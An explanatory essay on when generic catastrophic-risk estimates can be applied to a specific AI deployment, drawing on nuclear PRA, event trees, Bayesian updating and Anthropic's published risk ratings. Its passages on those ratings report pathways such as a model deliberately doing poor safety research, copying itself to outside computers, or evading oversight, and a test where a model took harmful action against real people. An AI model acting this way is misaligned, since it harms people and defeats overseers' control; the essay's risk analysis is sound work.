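# When generic catastrophic-risk estimates can be applied to a specific AI deployment

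## Generic and specific risk estimates

A generic risk estimate is a figure or rating for a class of systems or settings, such as the average failure rate of one type of pump across all the power stations that have one. A specific estimate describes one system in one setting and uses facts about that setting. When the setting is a physical site, engineers call this a site-specific estimate. Generic estimates cost less per user, because one study serves many users, and they draw on more experience than a single site can have, but an individual site may differ from the average. Applying an estimate for one population or setting to another is a transfer, and the result can be wrong even when the original estimate was right.

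Suppose an AI developer tests a new model in a chat window, behind a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and publishes a rating of "low" for the risk that the model contributes to a catastrophe. A regional electricity company wants to use the model for maintenance work. It plans to give the model a command line on its servers, a password for the software that schedules repairs, and permission to work overnight without asking anyone. The rating gives the company some evidence, since the developer has watched the model at work for weeks and the company has not. But the developer's testers never saw the repair software, and the company cannot work out from the rating alone which harms they had in mind, how much use they assumed, or whether they counted on the filter.

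Part of the difficulty is that the rating is labelled with a model's name. An AI model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the model together with what surrounds it. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) include tools, interfaces and scaffolding (the code that passes the model its instructions and carries out its commands), and they expect most risk modelling to assess the whole system rather than the model alone. The deployment setting covers the users, tools, permissions, safeguards, monitoring and scale of use. Internal use and testing count too, so the developer's chat window was also a deployment setting. The electricity company would run the same model in a different system and a different setting.

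### Risk, frequency and probability

"Low risk" can mean that an event is rare or that its consequences are minor. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, distinguishes the two in its *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013). It defines risk as the combined answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences might be.

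Likelihood can be expressed as a frequency, which is the expected number of occurrences per unit of time, or as a probability, which has no unit and lies between 0 and 1. NRC complains that people use the two words interchangeably. This matters little while the numbers are small. If occurrences are independent, an event with a frequency of 0.1 a year has a probability of about 0.095 of happening at least once in a given year. Over thirty years, however, the expected number of events is 3, while the probability of at least one is 0.95.

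A probability also depends on its author's assumptions. In NRC's *Evidence and Estimation*, a lecture from a course on reactor risk, every probability has the form P(X | C, H). X is the proposition of concern, for example that a certain pump fails less than once in a thousand demands. C stands for the conditions of the assessment, including its key assumptions, and H for the assessor's state of knowledge. Applying an estimate to another site changes C, even if X stays nominally the same. The lecture lists generic estimates among the common forms of evidence that inform H, along with operating data, model predictions and expert judgement. On that view, an assessor can use a generic estimate as evidence without having to either accept it unchanged or discard it.

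### A small event tree

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) breaks an accident into events, assigns each a frequency or probability, and combines them. Jackson and colleagues describe the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of such methods on a complex engineered system. One of PRA's main tools is the event tree, a diagram that starts with an initiating event (an upset that safeguards must respond to) and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. In the NRC's illustration, the initiating event is a jump from an aeroplane, and the tree branches at the main parachute and the reserve.

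In an example with invented numbers, a nuclear power station loses its outside electricity supply 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average. An emergency generator should then start, but fails to do so with probability 0.01. If it fails, the staff must connect a portable pump by hand to cool the reactor, and they fail with probability 0.05.

| Emergency generator | Portable pump | Result | Frequency per year |
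|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Safe | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 |
| Fails | Works | Safe | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.00095 |
| Fails | Fails | Core damage | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005 |

The frequency of core damage is 0.00005 a year, or once in 20,000 years of operation on average.

Generic estimates suit one of the three inputs better than the other two. Manufacturers sell much the same generator to many stations, so a figure such as 0.01 could come from a generic table. In 2004 one NRC office asked another to update the failure probabilities in the agency's plant models, and the resulting report covers about 50 types of component and 150 combinations of component and failure mode (a pump can fail to start or fail to keep running). The failure rate of the outside supply depends on the local grid and weather, and the 0.05 for the portable pump depends on how many people are on shift, how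 often they have practised and how far they must drag the pump. An analyst may start from an industry average for these two as well, but has more reason to doubt it.

Suppose the same generator is at the end of a weak power line, where the supply fails 0.3 times a year, and a small night crew fails to connect the pump one time in five. The frequency of core damage is then 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0006 a year, twelve times the earlier result, even though the figure from the generic table is the same.

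The estimate also depends on the site in a less visible way. The 0.05 is the probability that the pump fails given that the generator has failed. If both draw on one fuel tank, bad fuel can stop both, and the probability might be 0.5. The result would then be ten times higher, even though the generator's own failure record would be no worse. The NRC describes a real case in which a pressurised-water reactor loses the system that cools other components. This can force a shutdown and also disable the emergency cooling equipment that the shutdown requires. The NRC collects generic data on joint failures, but someone still has to inspect the site to find out whether two machines share a tank.

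The electricity company could draw a similar tree. Suppose the initiating event, a destructive command from the model, happens 0.1 times a year, and the safeguards are a filter that misses one such command in a hundred and a human reviewer who misses one in twenty. The result is again 0.00005 a year. If the model works overnight without approval, there is no reviewer, so 0.05 becomes 1 and the result becomes 0.001 a year, twenty times higher even though the model hasn't changed. The company needs the separate factors to calculate this, and a rating of "low" doesn't include them.

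It also needs the tree to be complete, which is harder to achieve for AI than for reactors. Classical PRA assumes that analysts can name most failure modes in advance. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption fits large language models poorly, because the models work in open-ended environments, make decisions in opaque ways and can fail in ways that hide their errors. A missing branch is worse than a wrong number. Analysts can replace the number once somebody has measured the right one, but nothing in the result shows them that a branch is missing.

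### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

An estimate involves two kinds of uncertainty. Chance variation (aleatory uncertainty) is the randomness of the events themselves, and study does not reduce it. Lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) shrinks as information comes in. If the outside supply fails 0.1 times a year on average, 37 per cent of ten-year periods will pass without a failure by chance. Uncertainty about whether the true frequency is 0.1 or 0.3 is epistemic. A decade without failures favours the lower figure, because a site with a frequency of 0.3 would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a decade. But a site with a frequency of 0.1 will often have a failure or two in ten years and look worse than it is.

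More experience reduces uncertainty about how often an event occurs. NRC compares a record of one event in ten years with a record of ten events in a hundred. Both give an estimate of 0.1 events a year, but the longer record leaves a much narrower range of plausible frequencies. With the shorter record, the analyst's starting assumption still influences the estimate. Bayesian updating is the formal way to combine that assumption with the record.

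Even a generic estimate from a very large record can be unsafe to transfer, because an average can be exact and still match no member of the class. Suppose half the sites in an industry lose power 0.01 times a year and half lose it 0.19 times. The industry average is 0.1, a frequency that no site has, and a century of extra data will confirm that average to several decimal places. This real spread among the members of a class is called population variability. A user who sees only a narrow range around the average can easily assume that the sites differ little.

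### Five labels

Applying a generic estimate to a specific deployment requires knowing the estimate's outcome, unit of exposure, population, assumed safeguards, and date.

The outcome is the event whose likelihood the analysts estimated. Reactor analysts calculate separate measures for damage to the core, release of radioactive material, and harm to people outside. The frequency of core damage can't be used as the frequency of deaths, because the containment building may keep the radioactive material inside. The NRC's safety goals use narrower measures, such as the yearly probability of prompt death for the average person living within a mile of the site boundary. The electricity company is worried about a blackout. If the developer rated only how much its model could help makers of biological weapons, the company has no rating for the risk of a blackout.

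Frequencies also need a unit of exposure. For reactors, the usual unit is the reactor-year, which is one calendar year for one reactor at any power level, so five reactors over one year make five reactor-years. Some analyses count only time at power, which gives a different number for the same reactor. For AI, the candidates include a year, a query and a deployment, and the choice matters a great deal. Suppose a model produces a certain harmful output once in ten million queries. A firm that sends 1,000 queries a day should expect one in about 27 years, and a service with a million queries a day should expect one every ten days. This conversion assumes that the two send similar queries and that a "query" is the same thing in both places, which is doubtful if a single query in one of them can keep an agent working all night.

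The population of a risk estimate is the class of cases it is based on, and a case can share that class's name without belonging to it. Some pressurised-water reactors can cool the core in an emergency by pumping water in while letting hot water out. The NRC explains that in certain plants the pumps can inject water at full reactor pressure. In others they cannot, so operators must first open relief valves in time. A generic failure probability for this manoeuvre would combine a task done by machines with one done by people under time pressure.

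The label for safeguards, which would cover the developer's filter, is the one publishers most easily leave out, because the people who made the estimate took the safeguards for granted. Reactor analysts who count on an effective emergency response when they calculate harm to the public are assuming adequate preparation for it. Manufacturers qualify safety equipment for the heat and humidity of the accidents that the plant's designers planned for, and the NRC warns that conditions in a severe accident are likely to differ. Safeguards also change within a single plant over a year, since automatic safety systems that are ready at full power may be blocked during a shutdown.

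Finally, the date of an estimate matters. A PRA matches a plant's design, procedures and performance at one point in time. Owners modify plants and components age, so analysts update the PRA. One that they keep continuously current is called a "living PRA". The generic tables that the NRC commissioned in 2004 use data from 1998 to 2002. An AI developer may change a model, its filter or its tools far more often than a utility modifies a plant, so an old estimate deserves more suspicion when applied to an AI deployment.

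### Reuse, adjust or analyse afresh

A user who has the labels can reuse the estimate as it stands, adjust it for the differences in the new setting, or analyse that setting afresh.

A generic estimate can be reused in a different setting if the differences between the settings could not change the decision. The NRC uses a similar test for assumptions, counting one as "key" only when it could affect the results that decision-makers rely on and so influence the decision. If the generic figure is one-thousandth of the level at which the company would refuse to go ahead, a difference that might double the risk is no reason to commission a study. The NRC reasons similarly about depth of analysis. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) must always be technically sound, but it needs only the scope and detail that its application demands.

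Adjusting a generic estimate is appropriate when the accident follows known steps but some of the inputs have changed. Reactor analysts do this when they adapt a model of ordinary equipment failures to earthquakes. They take loss of outside power as the initiating event and delete the branches in which power is restored. They add earthquake damage to structures and equipment, revise the probabilities of human error, and usually extend the safeguards' required operating time to 72 hours. This takes much more work than multiplying the old estimate by a factor, but less than rebuilding the whole model. They can also build a simplified model from scratch, which is better when so little of the old model still applies that adapting it would take longer or carry over assumptions that no longer hold.

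If the electricity company's staff only put questions to the model in a chat window, behind the same filter, the company can probably reuse the rating, provided that it covers the harms the company cares about. If the staff ask ten times as many questions, adjusting the rating for volume may be enough. The command line and the password open routes to harm that did not exist in the developer's tests, and adjusting the "low" rating cannot give a frequency for an event that was left out of the tree. The company needs a fresh analysis for that part of the plan, but it can still use the developer's test results as evidence about how the model behaves.

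## What published AI risk estimates measure

The electricity company could look for a more informative estimate than the developer's rating of "low". Published estimates of catastrophic AI risk mostly take one of three forms. Forecasting panels estimate the probability of a catastrophe anywhere in the world, analysts model particular attacks step by step, and developers rate the risk from their own models in words. None of these estimates was designed for a maintenance agent at a power company, so the company has to work out what each one measures before applying it to its own deployment.

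### Forecasts for the whole world

Organisations such as the Forecasting Research Institute ask a panel how likely a stated catastrophe is by a stated date and publish the median answer. The estimate covers every AI system on Earth, including models that no one has built yet, and depends on the safeguards each forecaster expects the world to have. Two forecasters can agree about today's models and still give different answers because one expects stricter laws.

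The median also hides disagreement. If five forecasters answer 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 20 per cent, the median is 1 per cent and the mean is 5.2 per cent. A reader who sees only the median can't tell this panel from one whose five members all answered 1 per cent.

Some risk estimates are conditional, for example on AI models matching experts at laboratory work. Suppose a panel puts the risk of a catastrophe at 2 per cent if the condition holds and 0.5 per cent if it doesn't, and the condition has a probability of 0.4. The overall estimate is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 per cent. This is the correct figure to quote until the condition comes true, after which the 2 per cent estimate applies.

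Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where 22 experts discussed who should make such estimates. Some thought superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions, could compete with specialists on certain questions. Others doubted this would extend to technical questions, such as whether a given model would help with a given step of a cyberattack. Most of a deployer's questions are technical.

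Even if the electricity company knew that the worldwide risk of an AI catastrophe was 1 per cent per decade and that the world had 1,000 AI deployments, it could not calculate the risk from its own deployment from those figures alone.

| How the risk is spread | Each of the ten riskiest | Each of the other 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Ten deployments carry 90% of the risk | 0.09% | about 0.0001% |

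The total is the same in both rows, so the company can't use it to determine which row is true or, in the second row, which column the company belongs in. If the second row is true, the equal-shares figure is 90 times too low for ten of the deployments and about ten times too high for the rest.

The number of deployments in the denominator also depends on how they are counted. A company that installs one agent at forty substations could be counted as having one deployment or forty. If a different counting method turns 1,000 deployments into 10,000, each deployment's equal share of the total risk falls to a tenth, even though the deployments themselves haven't changed. Some of the total risk may also come from outside any deployment, for instance if thieves copy a model and run it on their own machines.

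### Total risk and added risk

Dividing a total into shares assumes that the shares add up, and they often don't. The risk that a deployment adds is the difference between two totals:

added risk = risk with the deployment − risk without it

The risks added by individual AI models do not always sum to the risk they add together. Suppose five developers sell models that are equally useful to a terrorist group, and the risk of a successful attack is 1 per cent per decade while at least one model is on sale and 0.2 per cent if none is. Together the models add 0.8 percentage points. Withdrawing only one would not reduce the risk, because the group would switch to another, so each model's individual contribution is zero. Individual contributions can also sum to more than the total. If an attack needs two systems, such as one to plan it and another to carry it out, and removing either would prevent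 an attack that otherwise has a 1 per cent chance, each system adds 1 percentage point, and the two contributions sum to twice the total risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) on its Claude models makes a similar distinction. "Marginal" risk is the risk that Anthropic's systems add beyond the risk from other developers' systems. "Absolute" risk is the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In the example of the five models, each developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero while the industry as a whole made an attack five times as likely. Neither term refers to the risk that one customer adds by giving a model a password.

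The electricity company can find the added risk of its plan by subtracting the risk from staff who already do the work. Its invented event tree gave 0.001 destructive commands a year with no human reviewer. If staff cause the same damage 0.0004 times a year, replacing them with the model adds 0.0006 incidents a year. The company needs the total risk to decide whether the arrangement is tolerable, and the added risk to compare the model with the staff it replaces.

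### Scenario models

Scenario models have parts that a user can inspect and change. Jackson and colleagues summarise a six-step method that Murray and colleagues proposed in 2025. Analysts sort possible attacks by actor, target and means, and choose representative scenarios. They describe each scenario by the frequency of attempts, a chain of steps that must all succeed, and the amount of harm. They use historical data to estimate the baseline risk without AI. Experts then estimate how much AI changes each input, and the resulting increase in risk is called the "uplift".

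Barrett and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cyber offence. They took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. AI can change four things in their models: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the harm. A simple version of the calculation is

D = N × f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ × L

where D is the expected damage per year, N the number of attackers, f the attacks per attacker per year, p₁ to pₖ the probabilities of success at each step given success so far, and L the loss from a successful attack. With invented numbers for criminals who shut down company computers, it might look like this:

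| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 |
| Probability of getting in | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Probability of escaping detection | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Probability of shutting systems down | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Loss per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $2 million | $9.7 million |

The uplift is $7.7 million a year. The increases in the inputs multiply, so the damage is almost five times as high even though no single input rises by more than half.

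Filling in the right-hand column is the hard part. Barrett and colleagues asked human experts, and language models playing the part of experts, what a model's score on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench, implies for the inputs. Jackson and colleagues consider the language models' estimates promising because they can correlate closely with human ones, but note that researchers have yet to show that they are accurate in absolute terms. Correlation may be enough to rank two attacks, but reusing the $9.7 million figure requires absolute accuracy.

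The method represents the uncertainty in the experts' estimates with Beta distributions. A Beta distribution is a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and for a given mean it becomes narrower as a + b grows. Beta(3, 7) and Beta(30, 70) both have a mean of 0.3, but their standard deviations are about 0.14 and 0.05, so the second suits experts who are more certain. A Monte Carlo simulation draws one value at random from each distribution, multiplies these values and the other inputs together, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives a range for the yearly damage.

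Most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. The assumption can change the estimate a lot. For example, if three steps each have a success probability distributed as Beta(3, 7) and the draws are independent, the average probability of completing all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. If the three probabilities always rise and fall together, the same expert answers give an average of (3 × 4 × 5)/(10 × 11 × 12) = 0.045, about two-thirds higher.

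The baseline is also a growing weakness, because data on attacks without AI become scarce as attackers adopt AI without announcing it. Jackson and colleagues expect that analysts may eventually be able to measure uplift only by running experiments with recruited participants.

Still, a scenario model defines what it measures much more clearly than a world forecast does. It estimates the yearly damage from one kind of attack across all attackers and victims, assuming a certain level of defence and a certain generation of AI. The electricity company could use it to judge its exposure as a victim, after replacing the step probabilities with ones that reflect its own defences. But the calculation leaves out the company's plan to use a maintenance agent. Criminals will have AI whether or not the company does, so the plan affects this estimate only if the agent gives them a new way into the company's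 systems.

### Thresholds and bands

A separate proposal with Jackson as lead author addresses a different question, namely whether the risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks has crossed a level that should trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment or a mandatory audit. It uses a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each variable. In a small invented example, the probability of a damaging attack depends on whether a model has a certain hacking ability and on how strong the defences are:

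| | Strong defences | Weak defences |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the ability | 2% | 10% |
| Model lacks the ability | 1% | 2% |

If the ability has a probability of 0.3 and strong defences a probability of 0.6, the overall risk is about 2.5 per cent. The model is then tested for the ability, using a test that gives a positive result for 90 per cent of models with the ability and 20 per cent of models without it. If the result is positive, the probability of the ability rises to 0.66 and the overall risk to 3.9 per cent, which would cross a threshold of 3 per cent. For a site known to have strong defences, however, the same network gives 1.7 per cent. Whether the model crosses the threshold therefore depends on which defences the analyst assumes.

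The network makes that choice visible, but its tables grow quickly. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows, and somebody has to estimate every row. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it would need an extension to show attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

Wisakanto and colleagues' framework, PRA for AI, uses risk bands instead of exact probabilities. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do) and the areas of life it could affect. They consider harm from competence as well as from incompetence, and trace each path forwards from the system to the harm and backwards from the harm to the system. They then record a risk band and the assumptions behind it. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) include this work in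 an emerging effort to adapt established risk methods to frontier AI, but consider such applications still limited.

This may be the most usable of the methods for the electricity company, because the command line and the password would go directly into the assessment as affordances. Its drawback is that bands, unlike yearly frequencies, can't be multiplied by a number of sites or added together.

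### Missing scenarios

A scenario model covers only the scenarios its builders include. Drawing on the workshop's discussion, Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds, because they cover a fraction of the ways things could go wrong. Such an estimate can still help compare two safeguards or find the most important pathway, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe, which calls for an upper bound or a worst case.

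Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, explain the gap with a model from insurance. The total loss over a period is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t and each Z is the loss from one of them. They divide the possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who works only from past events has in effect set the frequency of the other two groups to zero, and a scenario model does the same for the last group.

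As a remedy, they propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probabilities and losses, repeating the process many times. They cite a precedent in American terrorism insurance. In 2024 the federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, in a scenario that specified the street corner and the wind direction. Insurers had no record of such an event, but they could look up which nearby buildings they covered.

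Carpenter and colleagues expect their process to curb pessimism as well, since a story may look less likely once somebody has to spell it out and estimate its probability. The term "lower bound" therefore needs care, because the sum of the estimates for five scenarios is reliably a lower bound on the total risk only if those estimates are not too high. If experts overestimate each one tenfold, the sum may exceed the true total even with many scenarios missing.

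A lower bound on worldwide harm can't be used as a lower bound on the harm from a single deployment. Even if one kind of attack does at least $10 million of damage a year worldwide, a particular deployment may add nothing to it.

### Anthropic's ratings

Developers' ratings are the published estimates most like the "low" that the electricity company started with. Anthropic has rated the risk from misalignment, meaning roughly that a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developers would reject, several times in less than a year. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic kept almost the same wording in February 2026. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, rated the risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. In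 August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low".

It is hard to say how much Anthropic's assessment of alignment risk changed when it rose from "very low" to "low". The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, and Anthropic's usage supports that doubt. Its February report rates three of its four categories of risk "very low", in two cases adding "but not negligible", yet its summary calls the risks "low" for each. In June, two months before announcing the rise, Anthropic wrote in the system card for its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that its overall assessment "remains" that alignment risk is low. Perhaps "low" in those passages was meant to include "very low". Neither word can be compared with a numerical limit such as one in 100,000 a year.

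A reader also needs to know whether a risk rating describes a catastrophe or an event that makes one more likely. In February Anthropic considered eight pathways, mostly through the use of models inside the company. For example, a model might deliberately do poor work on safety research, or copy itself to outside computers. None of the eight is itself a catastrophe, but each would make a later one more likely, and Anthropic gives an increase of 50 per cent or more as an example of the scale it means. If the catastrophe otherwise had a probability of 1 per cent, a 50 per cent increase would add 0.5 percentage points. If such sabotage had a probability of 2 per cent, it would therefore add 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 percentage points to the overall probability of catastrophe. The probability of the sabotage is 200 times the probability it adds to the catastrophe.

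The August report has a more explicit structure, which the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out. Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misalignment after safeguards are taken into account. It divides the main part of this risk into three types of misalignment. For each type, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment occurs by the harm it would cause and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Two of these types are "pervasive" misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of inputs, and "context-dependent" misalignment, which would appear only in particular circumstances.

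| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low expected harm, combining the first two factors | (combined) | Low |

The first row matters most to anyone thinking of applying the result to another deployment. The probability is high because Anthropic has already seen misalignment of the known type, and the risk is low only because the harm is low and safeguards stop most of it. Both the harm and the safeguards depend on the setting. If a customer connects the model to dangerous equipment or has weaker monitoring than Anthropic, the probability is still high, but the harm and the risk may no longer be low.

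Much of the argument also depends on the claim that the models cannot secretly evade Anthropic's oversight. If they could, a lack of observed misconduct would be much weaker evidence that misconduct is rare. Anthropic separately argues that its eight pathways cover the important possibilities. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls that argument unsatisfying, and thezvi rejects it, arguing that ruling out eight pathways identified in advance does not rule out the rest. This is the same problem of missing scenarios, and expressing the rating in words does not solve it.

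### Why the rating moved

Between February and August, Anthropic changed the estimate as well as the word.

| Label | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Outcome | Actions by a model, deliberate or inadvertent, that raise the risk of a later catastrophe | Misaligned actions that raise the risk of significant later harm, excluding honest mistakes |
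| Unit of exposure | None stated with the rating | Expected total harm, with no period in the definition |
| Population | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an unreleased internal model |
| Safeguards | Monitoring, security controls and code review | The same kinds, counted in the fraction of harm not prevented |
| Date | February 2026 | 15 July 2026 |

The models are more capable and the definition is narrower in at least one respect, so the two ratings are not directly comparable. The change in definition matters to the electricity company because the August rating excludes honest mistakes, such as its agent misreading an instruction and shutting down a substation.

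Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic attributed the rise to new evidence from recent cybersecurity incidents. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the main incident occurred during a test of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had removed the model's usual safeguards and given it internet access, and the model took potentially harmful action against real people and organisations. The institute ran the test between 25 and 28 July, after the date Anthropic's report nominally covers.

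Anthropic described the higher rating as a precaution and maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Thezvi objects that Anthropic rates one component, the risk that somebody deliberately engineers misalignment, as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one component. The objection is right if Anthropic uses the same scale for both ratings. Thezvi is inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

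Anthropic also revised a risk rating retroactively. In February it had called the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", partly because filters block dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the company's disclosure in August that contractors had used its models without those filters over an eleven-month period. Anthropic searched the surviving records and found no evidence of concerning misuse, as ai.rud.is reports, but it raised the February rating to "low". Anyone who reused the original rating in the meantime would have relied on a safeguard that was switched off in part of Anthropic's own operations.

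## Combining a generic estimate with local evidence

To apply a generic estimate, a user has to choose a class to take it from, and every deployment belongs to many classes. Suppose a hospital gives an AI coding agent, which writes and runs software, access to the programs that manage patient records. The hospital wants to know how often the agent will corrupt those records badly enough to disrupt treatment. It finds three incident rates, here with invented numbers:

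| Class | Serious corruptions per deployment per year |
|---|---|
| Coding agents in all industries | 0.2 |
| Hospital record systems, with or without AI | 0.02 |
| All deployments of the same AI model | 0.05 |

All three rates can be correct, even though the highest is ten times the lowest. Their average is 0.09, but that figure depends on which classes were studied. The three rates also don't determine the rate for deployments that belong to all three classes. Coding agents that run on this model in hospitals might have a lower incident rate than any of the three classes, because hospitals keep good backups, or a higher one, because the agents misread old hospital software.

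### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They used to see it mainly as a problem for frequentists, who define a probability as the share of cases in a class that turn out a certain way. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that it also affects the other main interpretations of probability, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Some versions of these interpretations avoid the problem, but Hájek thinks they leave unclear why probability should guide decisions. For example, if a forecaster only has to keep her probabilities consistent with one another, she could answer either 0.2 or 0.02 for the hospital without making a mistake.

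Hájek answers the metaphysical question of which of the hospital's probabilities is the true one by saying that probability is fundamentally conditional. Corruption has one probability given that the system is a coding agent and another given that it belongs to a hospital, and there is no further, unconditional probability to find. The NRC's notation P(X | C, H) fits this view. Hájek concedes that this leaves open the epistemological question of which conditional probability the hospital should act on.

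An older rule, from Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For the hospital, the narrowest class is coding agents on the same model in other hospitals. If there are only three of those, with two years of use among them and no incidents, that is too little data for reliable statistics. The legal scholar Edward Cheng's *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009) treats the choice as one between statistical models, so a narrower class is better only if the extra detail improves predictions enough to make up for the smaller number of cases. This is good advice for someone with thousands of cases to divide up, but the hospital has hardly any.

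### Exchangeability

A class is a suitable source for an estimate if its members are exchangeable with the case at hand, meaning that nothing known before looking at the local data distinguishes the case from the others. Formally, swapping the names of any two members would not change any of the assessor's probabilities.

An assessor can treat a hundred hospitals as exchangeable even if their rates of corrupted records differ widely, as long as she can't tell which hospitals have the high rates. This judgement depends on what she knows, so learning something relevant to the rates can overturn it even if nothing changes at the hospitals. Suppose she learns that the hospital she is assessing lets the agent write directly to live records, while the other 99 make it work on a copy. She now has a reason to expect a higher rate there, so the average for the other 99 is no longer a fair starting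 point.

Reactor analysts apply this idea when they decide which components to group together. EPRI (2013), the research institute of the American electric power industry, gives the example of valves in its guidelines on PRA data. The American standard for PRA forbids analysts to group valves that open and close in frequent tests with valves that are never tested and will probably never operate, even if they are the same model. The reason is that a valve nobody has moved for years may have seized without anyone noticing.

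A site's record also counts as evidence about its future only if the site's past and future are exchangeable. If the vendor replaces the hospital's model in March, the incident log from before March describes a different system, and the hospital has to decide how much of it still applies.

When exchangeability holds, the assessor can treat the site's unknown frequency as a random draw from the frequencies in the class. This allows reactor analysts to combine a generic estimate with a local record. If exchangeability fails, the assessor can look for a narrower class or adjust the estimate for the known difference.

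### Updating a generic estimate

Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues (1980) set out the method for nuclear plants in *Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies*. They built generic distributions for component failure rates from published information, then used Bayes' theorem to update them with data from the plant under study. The generic distribution is called the prior, and the updated distribution is called the posterior. The NRC later published a manual on such calculations, *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), which EPRI and plant analysts still refer to.

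For events that occur over time, the usual prior is a gamma distribution, a curve over the positive numbers with two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/b and its variance is a/b². If λ is the unknown frequency, the height of the curve is proportional to

λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

If events occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of k events in T years is proportional to

λ^k × e^(−λT)

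Bayes' theorem multiplies the two. The powers of λ add up, and so do the exponents, which gives

λ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+T)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with parameters a + k and b + T. Its mean is therefore

posterior mean = (a + k) / (b + T)

An analyst can think of the prior as a record of *a* events in *b* years from elsewhere, and add the site's own *k* events in *T* years to it.

Suppose that the industry record suggests a prior with a = 0.5 and b = 50 years for floods in a pump room, so that the prior mean is 0.01 a year. The prior is wide. It puts 90 per cent of its probability between 0.00004 and 0.038 a year. A station with twenty years of records would then calculate:

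| Floods in 20 years | Posterior mean per year | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5/70 = 0.007 | 0.00003 to 0.027 |
| One | 1.5/70 = 0.021 | 0.0025 to 0.056 |
| Two | 2.5/70 = 0.036 | 0.008 to 0.079 |

Two floods in twenty years is a rate of 0.1 a year, ten times the industry average. The posterior mean of 0.036 is a weighted average of the two rates, with a weight of b/(b + T) = 50/70 on the industry average and 20/70 on the local record. A station with the same flood record but a prior of a = 5 and b = 500 would also start from 0.01 a year, but its posterior mean would be only 7/520 = 0.013. The value of b therefore matters as much as the average, and a table that lists only averages omits it.

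A similar formula covers safeguards that either work or fail each time they are needed. If the prior for the probability of failure is a Beta(a, b) distribution and the safeguard fails k times in N attempts, the posterior mean is (a + k)/(a + b + N).

The method also makes the choice of reference class less important if the local record is long enough. The hospital could turn each of its three rates into a prior with a = 0.5 and b = 2.5, 25 and 10 years respectively. After ten years without a corruption, the three estimates would be 0.04, 0.014 and 0.025 a year. The highest would then be less than three times the lowest, down from ten times. So the hospital doesn't need to decide which reference class is right if it can wait ten years, although it will have replaced the model many times by then.

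### What a clean record can show

Now suppose that the prior concerns a catastrophe with a mean frequency of 0.00001 a year. With a = 0.5, b is 50,000 years. After ten years without a catastrophe, the posterior mean is

0.5 / 50,010 = 0.000009998 a year

The estimate has fallen by one part in 5,000. The site would need 50,000 clean years to halve it. Even if a thousand sites all had the same frequency and all stayed clean for ten years, pooling their records would only lower the estimate from 0.00001 to 0.0000083.

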